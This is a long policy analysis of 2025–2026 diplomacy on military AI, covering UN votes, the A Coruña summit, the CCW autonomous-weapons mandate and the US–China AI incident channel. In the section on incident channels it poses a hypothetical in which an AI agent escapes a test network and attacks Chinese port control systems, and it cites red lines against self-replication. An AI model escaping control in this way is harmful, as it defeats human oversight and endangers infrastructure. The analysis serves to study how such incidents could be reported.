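The United States, Britain and France gave one specific reason for opposing the draft, that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some substance, since a better warning system could prevent an accidental war. But it is a weak explanation for voting against the resolution. Switzerland made a similar complaint and voted in favor, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Human control is also compatible with using AI to reduce false alarms.

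In the same statement, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise of human control over actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision. Those actions include most of what a command system does, so the promise largely met the demand they were rejecting, which was for human control over these systems. They were presumably objecting to something else in the resolution, or to the Assembly making the demand at all.

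Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and disclose information about them.

China also explained its vote, but Mennesson and Harjani report only that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear weapon states. This is hard to interpret because Russia and the Western governments gave different reasons. China may have shared the Western complaint about benefits, Russia's complaint about the forum, or some of both. The text suggests another motive, because China would have had to extend its Lima commitment from one decision to an entire network of systems and publish a policy on how it runs that network. The request to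 publish may have been harder to accept than the broader commitment because China's government is so secretive about its nuclear forces.

Egypt supported the resolution, but its delegate regretted that Mexico had already weakened the draft considerably to win broader support, only for the nuclear weapon states to "turn their back" anyway.

### Why a government might agree in Lima and refuse in New York

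Britain and France also voted against the text and gave the same reasons as the United States, so the change of president in Washington cannot be the main explanation for the American vote. A Democratic administration might well have joined its two nuclear allies in opposing the text. The Trump administration was, however, more hostile to UN work on AI in general, and it also voted against that year's resolution on other military uses of AI, which Britain and France did not oppose.

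Reciprocity probably mattered more. In Lima, each government received the same promise it gave, from the rival whose weapons it feared. In New York, more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons made demands of the nine states that have them and offered nothing comparable in return. The United States had reason to prefer a promise from China to a resolution from Mexico, because it saw its rivals' conduct as the obstacle to disarmament. Three days after the committee vote, the American delegate said that the obstacle was not a shortage of "conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate blamed China and Russia for failing to engage in meaningful arms control and accused China of the largest nuclear buildup since the end of the Cold War.

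The General Assembly can also build on a resolution in later years. Resolution 80/23 returns the subject to the Assembly in 2026, where a majority could ask for more detailed policies, reports or some form of monitoring. Biden and Xi, by contrast, controlled every word of the sentence in their readout, and nobody could amend it the following year. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This would explain why those governments opposed a resolution that created no new body and cost no money.

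Some of the opposition from the United States, Britain and France also came from the dispute over nuclear disarmament and had little to do with AI. The resolution treats human control as a temporary measure until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, and the three countries voted against several other nuclear texts on the same day.

A training limit negotiated between Washington and Beijing would avoid most of these objections, because each would gain a restriction on the other's programs and neither would face demands from a UN majority. It would, however, require far more disclosure than resolution 80/23, Mexico's text, which called for governments to publish a policy on human control. For the limit to be credible, both governments would have to report what their military computers were doing and let the other side check.

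## 2025 and 2026: UN votes, the A Coruña summit and the Geneva review conference

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI and resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons. The United States voted against both, although it had voted for the previous year's texts on the same subjects. Over the next twelve months it declined to endorse the outcome of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, and opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva. China continued to call for UN leadership on military AI. It abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, did not endorse the A Coruña text and accepted no new limit on the PLA.

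### Three days of talks for $77,600

The Netherlands and South Korea again led the resolution on military AI, and 63 states had co-sponsored it when the First Committee voted on November 6. In resolution 80/58, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Governments would discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps, according to the United Nations.

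The committee's secretary said the exchanges would last three days and be open to all member states, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The UN's disarmament office would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The secretariat estimated the extra cost at $77,600, made up of $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for the travel of two officials and $2,400 for a sound technician.

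The resolution does not restrict any weapon, use or training run. The committee voted separately on 14 of its paragraphs, and none received more than four votes against, according to Reaching Critical Will's tallies. The paragraph convening the exchanges passed by 148 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly | United States | China |
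|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/58, military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |

The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against both resolutions in the Assembly, and Belarus also voted against the one on autonomous weapons. China almost certainly voted for resolution 80/58, since the only other possibility is that it did not vote.

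### The American argument against resolution 80/58

After the committee approved the draft, the American delegation explained its vote. It objected to where the resolution might lead, not to any particular paragraph. The delegation said that the Trump administration would reject every UN effort to assert control over AI, and that the resolution risked being a first step toward a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American warfighters. It also said that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

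The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI, including by armed forces. It said the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. It welcomed talks with other countries about military AI, as long as they took place outside the UN.

This badly exaggerates what resolution 80/58 does. Nobody can control an army through a three-day meeting at which no government has to agree to anything. The sponsors had tried to address such worries before the vote. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the text respected each country's different pace and that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". South Korea described the exchanges as part of a step-by-step process.

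That assurance would not satisfy a government that dislikes where the steps are likely to lead. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also began with informal meetings of experts, and twelve years later most participants wanted a treaty. The American delegation was therefore right that UN discussions can create pressure for binding rules. The appeal to sovereignty is weaker, because the Assembly cannot impose a treaty on a state that refuses to join it.

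Ten days before the vote, the delegation had said in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that military AI would reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield, and that it would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The administration thus welcomed AI as a way to verify limits on other weapons while rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI itself.

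The American argument would be much stronger against a training limit, because a limit that covered the Pentagon really would control both a critical technology and the armed forces. But the delegation objected specifically to control by international bodies, which doesn't rule out a limit that the United States negotiates directly with China.

### Russia's objection was almost the opposite

Russia had also voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI. Its delegate told the committee that the new draft promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use". In Russia's view, criteria such as "human-centered" and "trustworthy" were not part of international humanitarian law. The delegate also objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to exaggerating the risks of a technology that could reduce errors in combat.

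Russia wanted to move the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, where it would cost nothing extra. It said that at the consultations on autonomous weapons in New York that May, a few states had merely repeated well-known positions. That criticism is plausible, but many of the same diplomats would have taken part in the Commission's discussions.

Iran also disliked the word "responsible", which it considered selective and restrictive. It went further than Russia on the law, arguing that it was premature to claim that international humanitarian law fully applies to AI. Belarus complained that the text did not define its key concepts.

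The United States and Russia voted the same way but agreed on little. Russia rejected terminology that the United States had done more than any other government to spread, by issuing the Political Declaration and supporting the first two REAIM summits.

### China's abstention on autonomous weapons

In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the members of the CCW to work toward completing the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". The Geneva expert group was already drafting these elements under its existing mandate. The Assembly also encouraged further discussion of the legal, ethical, humanitarian and security questions that the weapons raise.

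China abstained, as it had in 2023, and so did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. China's abstention is even harder to reconcile with its support for a binding protocol than the one in 2023, because the Assembly was now asking the Geneva group to prepare to negotiate that kind of agreement. China may have voted differently on the two resolutions in 2025 because resolution 80/58 only committed governments to three days of discussions, while resolution 80/57 let a majority in New York push the Geneva talks toward a result.

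Four days before the Assembly voted, China's State Council published a white paper on arms control that covers military AI. It repeats the call for prudence from China's 2021 position paper and, like that paper, sets no standard that another government could apply to the PLA. It also says people should stay in control of weapons and supports a central role for the UN.

### A Coruña: 35 of 85

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 initially endorsed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", and the total later reached 40. In Seoul, 61 of 96 had endorsed the Blueprint. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed "Pathways to Action". China did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts.

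Reuters reported that the document contains 20 principles. The endorsers affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and operator training. The summits in The Hague and Seoul had already covered these points. The endorsers also encourage governments to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", a condition that lets governments keep secret the programs their rivals would most like to know about.

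The United States did not sign the summit's text, although three months earlier its delegation in New York had welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN, and REAIM is outside the UN. The text was not binding, created no institution and contained principles close to those the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. The United States could have signed it if its only objection had been to centralized control by the UN. The administration seems to have been unwilling to endorse any multilateral text that might later count against its forces. In the month before the summit, the Department of War had issued an AI strategy whose only restriction on military AI was that its use be lawful.

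China's absence was less surprising. At the first summit, its officials had already recommended moving the discussion to the UN, and China had not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint either. Its preference for the UN does not fully explain its decision, because it had the same preference in 2023 and still endorsed the Hague text, which called for less than later texts did.

Support also fell among many countries other than the United States and China. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, had made some governments hesitate to sign. An army that expects to fight alongside American forces, or to buy American software, has a practical reason not to adopt standards that the United States has declined. Some governments were also uneasy about endorsing policies more concrete than those of the earlier summits.

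The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The usual solution is an agreement that also binds the adversaries and lets each side check the other. The A Coruña summit could not provide such an agreement because the United States, China and Russia did not endorse its text.

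### The American position hardens before the review conference

In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for that year's draft resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than a year earlier. The growing majority could not decide the outcome in Geneva, where the CCW's Seventh Review Conference was due to consider whether to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

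In early September, the Geneva expert group held its last session before the conference. According to diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), most participants supported a draft text that could prepare the way for negotiations, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view.

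The United States also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington was seeking consensus. The approaches also show that the administration took the Geneva talks more seriously than its statements about the UN suggested. With a veto in the CCW, American diplomats could shape the outcome there without conceding any authority to the General Assembly.

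On October 22 a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting that year (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, summarizing Guardian reporting). Britain did not join the call.

### Competing proposals for a mandate

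Delegates began meeting on November 16 to choose a mandate for the expert group. Reuters described several of the options that day in a report that The Straits Times published as *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The table also includes the final decision.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding protocol |
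| Chair of the conference | Two years | Binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Mandate adopted on November 21 | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | Left open |

Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries worldwide in favor of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. That count includes countries outside the CCW, which has 128 members. Halfway through the conference, the campaign listed 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

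France and Germany are hard to place in these counts. In October they joined the Irish-led call for a strict mandate, but in November they backed negotiations that would leave the legal form open, and the Guardian listed them among the countries that resisted a binding law. They may have wanted to start drafting a text quickly without promising in advance to be bound by it. More countries evidently supported negotiations than supported a treaty.

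### Whether existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon an army uses. Most governments at the conference replied that the law was not designed for automated decisions about targets.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, argued in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving decisions about life and death to an algorithm is ethically wrong, and that better technology cannot change this. She also stressed that a commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force, because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

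Whether new rules are needed depends on their purpose. Existing law concerns whom an army attacks and how much harm it should expect to cause, and it does not require a person to examine each target. If the aim is to reduce wrongful deaths, the American case is reasonable, because better testing and stricter enforcement of existing law might achieve it, and autonomous weapons might even help. But the American case does not address the view that a person ought to make the decision to kill regardless of accuracy. On that view, existing law has a gap that only a new rule can close.

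The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, proposed bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A strict ban on systems that people cannot understand might keep large neural networks out of weapons altogether, but it would not stop a military from training them for other purposes.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not necessarily apply to the AI that armed forces use most. According to investigative reports that the Guardian cited, the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If fifty officers shared the work, each would have three minutes per decision. That may be too little time to find a mistake, but as long as an officer approves every strike, the system is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition.

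### Russia's delays and the American veto

Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to keep the European Union, an observer, from speaking. On substance, Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

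The Guardian published the most detailed account of the closing night, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and bad faith, but said the American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The exclusion of several non-member countries caused another dispute on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair.

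Russia therefore received most of the blame, which it deserved for the wasted time. But the conference would not have agreed on a treaty mandate even if Russia had been more cooperative, because the United States also opposed one and had the same veto. American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, but this did not change the American position in Geneva.

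### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The negotiators reached a compromise early on November 21. The expert group will "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Governments will not decide whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group has finished drafting it.

The compromise combines the chair's timetable with the legal formula that Britain, France and Germany had suggested. The United States accepted two years instead of five and lost its guarantee that the result would be non-binding. Neither concession weakens its position much, because it can still block a treaty in 2028. The group needs consensus on the text, and CCW members would need consensus again to adopt it as a protocol. The consensus rule also lets Russia and China each insist on a weaker text.

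Even if governments adopted a new CCW protocol, it would not enter into force until six months after twenty states had accepted it. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

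Thöni has a point, because the members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years and have now agreed to draft an instrument by a set date. The governments most able to build these weapons have the least reason to hurry, and it is unclear whether the instrument will restrict anything.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Those treaties show that a willing coalition can act quickly, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

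### What China supports and what it has accepted

The Guardian listed China and Iran among the countries that said they supported or would accept a new protocol. This position put China closer to the majority than the United States was, and it is consistent with what Chinese delegates have said in Geneva since 2016. But China risked little by supporting a protocol that Washington and Moscow were certain to block, and in any negotiations it could still have insisted on the narrow definition from its 2022 paper.

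The drafting in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of China's support for a treaty, because the expert group will have to settle which weapons the instrument covers. China will have offered a concession if it stops requiring that a prohibited weapon have all five characteristics in its 2022 definition, or if it agrees that a person must be able to suspend every autonomous weapon. If it repeats that definition, this would suggest that its support was mainly diplomatic.

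China has consistently supported UN leadership in general but has been selective in practice. It voted for the scientific panel on AI, which excludes military matters, and apparently for resolution 80/58, which provides only for discussions among governments. It abstained when the Assembly asked for specific action, namely progress toward negotiations on autonomous weapons (resolution 80/57) and a published policy on human control of nuclear command systems (resolution 80/23). Its agreed commitments on military AI are the eleven guiding principles, the Hague text and the Lima statement, none of which is legally binding.

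China has accepted binding limits on other weapons. Like the United States, it is a party to the protocol on blinding lasers and has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In those cases, negotiators had defined what was forbidden and governments had decided they could do without it.

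## 2026: the Trump-Xi summits and the dialogue on super intelligence

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In Beijing they agreed that their governments would talk about AI. In Washington they agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for reporting serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but this does not appear in the Chinese readout. None of these steps limits the training of AI models, and only the one Bessent described would limit their use.

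### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

Trump's state visit to China from May 13 to 15 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. They planned a protocol on best practices for keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Such a protocol would target criminals and terrorists and would not restrict either country's armed forces. Bessent added that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead.

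On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of two leading AI powers working together to develop the technology and improve its governance, but did not mention a protocol or armed forces.

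The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both governments used the doctrine's phrase, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but in Liu's reading they understood it differently. On AI, Bessent described a practical measure against third parties, while Guo described a partnership between equals.

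In July, Reuters reported that the two governments would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September. These would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The previous official talks were a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They pointed to China's new partnerships with 28 countries, formed at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). In May, Bessent had similarly attributed China's interest in talks to a U.S. advantage in AI. Each side told its own public that the other was negotiating from weakness, which made the talks easier to defend at home but would make any concession harder to justify.

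### Washington in September: two versions of one agreement

Two weeks before the summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) reports that he then spent much of the final preparatory meetings with Chinese officials discussing the incident channel.

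Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), and each government published its own list of outcomes. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late the following evening. The Chinese list appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which differ slightly.

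| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
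| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump introduced the term "super intelligence" because he disliked the name "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses it for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes continued to use "AI".

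The difference in wording is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing. It could matter if the two governments had to decide whether to discuss an event through the channel. If a small recognition model caused a drone to attack the wrong ship, that would plainly be an AI incident, but few people would call the model super intelligence.

Neither passage on AI mentions armed forces. The Chinese list covers them in a separate paragraph after the eight outcomes, where the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, calls the Chinese statement light on details.

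There are therefore two planned lines of communication, one for AI incidents and one for military crises, and a failure of military AI could fall under both. The officers responsible for military crises would probably handle a collision between a drone and a warship, though they may know little about the software. Whoever runs the AI channel would handle an attack on foreign computers by a commercial model. It is unclear which channel a government would use to report such an attack by a classified military model, or whether it would report it at all.

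### How an incident channel could work

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Either country could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

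After the Washington summit, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel would have to handle incidents like the following hypothetical one. An AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, escapes from an American company's test network and begins to spread through the control systems of Chinese ports. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American IP addresses, and their superiors have to consider whether the US government ordered it.

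For a warning to help, the company must notice the escape and tell American officials. The officials must then decide that it is serious enough to report, and be able to reach the right person in Beijing at any hour. Their message should explain when the agent escaped, which systems it attacks, how to recognize its traffic and how to stop it. A Chinese duty officer must then pass this to the engineers at the ports, who can compare it with what they see. If any of these steps is delayed, Beijing might have to decide how to respond before the warning arrives.

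Chinese officials would also have reason to doubt the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident. The instructions for stopping the agent make the warning more believable, because an attacker would not want to give away the means to end its own attack.

Some invented numbers show how much such a warning could change. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. It expects Washington to send a useful warning after 80 percent of accidents, and after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, as a deception. If a warning arrives, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls from 50 percent to

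(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11 percent.

If no warning arrives, it rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82 percent.

Once each side expects the other to warn it of incidents, it will take silence as evidence of hostility. If the company in the example had not noticed that its agent had escaped, its government could not have sent a warning, and the channel would have made the crisis worse. A channel therefore works well only if governments can detect incidents in their own countries, which requires them to oversee the companies that train and test models. The Trump administration has been wary of such oversight.

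### What would count as an incident

The United States and China could look to an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and announce certain missile tests in advance.

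AI incidents are more common and harder to recognize than the events in that agreement. Developers regularly see models do things in tests that nobody intended, and reporting all of these would make the few that matter hard to find. A threshold based on harm, such as deaths or damage to foreign infrastructure, would be clearer, but the alert might come only after the harm had occurred.

A definition could also draw on several red lines for AI systems that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another was that no system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. The scientists wrote the red lines as limits on what AI should be able to do, but the red lines could also serve as a list of events to report.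 A model that copied itself to outside computers without approval would be reportable even if it had not yet damaged anything.

Bessent's phrase "its models" is also a problem because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If a criminal gang in a third country modifies one and uses it to attack American hospitals, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospitals do. A duty to warn makes little sense in such a case, although a duty to answer questions might be reasonable.

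The hotline idea does not cover deliberate operations by either government, because no military will announce a cyberattack through a hotline. At most, one government could use the channel to ask about an attack, and the other could use it to deny responsibility.

### Shenzhen in November: Bessent's account and the Chinese readout

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump had taken a similar position in September, when he agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

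The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, and counted it among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at some length. He described the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
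- SI should not be allowed to be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such statement. In it, Xi recommends that the two countries strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the readout does not present this as a joint commitment. It says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general. It attributes no remark about AI to Trump.

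China may have left the understanding out because readouts are short and its officials thought "human control" already covered military decisions. In 2023 China's defense ministry promised "absolute human control" over weapon systems, which is stricter than anything Bessent described. Or the leaders may have spoken only in general terms, and Bessent may have made their exchange sound more definite than it was. The shifts in his wording make this quite plausible, since someone reporting an agreed sentence would normally repeat it.

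Both governments recorded the Lima statement of November 2024 in their readouts, but the public record of the Shenzhen understanding consists mostly of a television interview with the US Treasury secretary, who has no command over military forces.

### "Any" decision or "major" actions

Bessent's wordings differ greatly. The table applies the first two, read literally, to hypothetical systems, with the Lima statement for comparison.

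| What happens | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders fuel and spare parts by itself | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A drone finds and attacks a tank by itself, in an offensive that a general ordered | Forbidden, unless the general's order is enough | Allowed | Allowed |
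| An officer approves a model's list of targets after a few seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model attacks a rival's power grid without orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A model launches a nuclear missile without orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad wording would forbid some office software and many autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits. Trump seems unlikely to have agreed to this in the same week that American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

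The narrow wording is almost certainly closer to what the leaders meant. Under it, people decide whether to start a major operation, and software may make many of the decisions that follow. The word "involved" weakens this wording further, as it weakened the Western promise of 2022 on nuclear weapons. Bessent's third version concerns only the launch of an operation, so machines could largely conduct a war that a president had ordered.

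Even so, the narrow understanding would go beyond Lima by covering conventional and cyber operations as well as nuclear ones. A model that could start a large cyberattack without orders is a more realistic danger than one with control of nuclear missiles. Cyber operations run at computer speed, so a commander may be tempted to authorize automatic retaliation. If both governments confirmed in writing that a person must approve any such attack, they would rule out an option that some officers might want.

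The understanding currently restricts use, applies to both militaries and cannot be checked. A government that suffered an attack could not tell from the damage whether a person had ordered it.

Bessent also said the administration could accept such a restriction because the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and would not be affected by the race for AI supremacy. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The administration had tightened its chip controls on China that Monday. In his view, then, the two countries can agree on who gives the orders while each tries to build the more powerful system. A training limit could not be separated from the competition in this way, because model size is a large part of what the two countries are competing over.

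### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November. On November 17, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month.

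A conversation between leaders would be a poor substitute for talks between specialists, who need days to compare methods for testing models. Leaders who also had to discuss tariffs and Taiwan would have only a few minutes for the subject.

Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unfinished business is tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce, which the leaders extended in September by only two months. On AI, the two governments could use the meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel or to publish an agreed sentence on military decisions. Either would be a modest step, but it would show that the autumn's announcements had led to some work.

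### The Cold War comparison

Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures and compares them with those of the Cold War. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. In 1972 the two navies also agreed on rules for ships and aircraft operating near one another, and their officers met regularly to discuss violations.

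These measures were worth having even though they left both arsenals intact. They required each side only to want to avoid an accidental war, not to trust the other's intentions. The same is true of AI, where an accident could look like an attack and commanders might have little time to tell the difference.

The comparison with the Cold War calls for caution for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union and the United States knew what they were reporting. Second, each could check the other's messages against its own observations, because radar and satellites can detect a missile launch. Much of what an AI system does is visible only to the people who run it, so the receiving government would have to take more on trust than its Cold War predecessors did.

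China has also been a less reliable partner for such lines than the Soviet Union was. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often withheld communication when they believed the other side had behaved badly, whereas in American thinking a crisis is when the line should stay open. China also suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump to avoid major disruptions over the island. Beijing is most likely to stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan, which is also when a dangerous misunderstanding about military AI is most likely.

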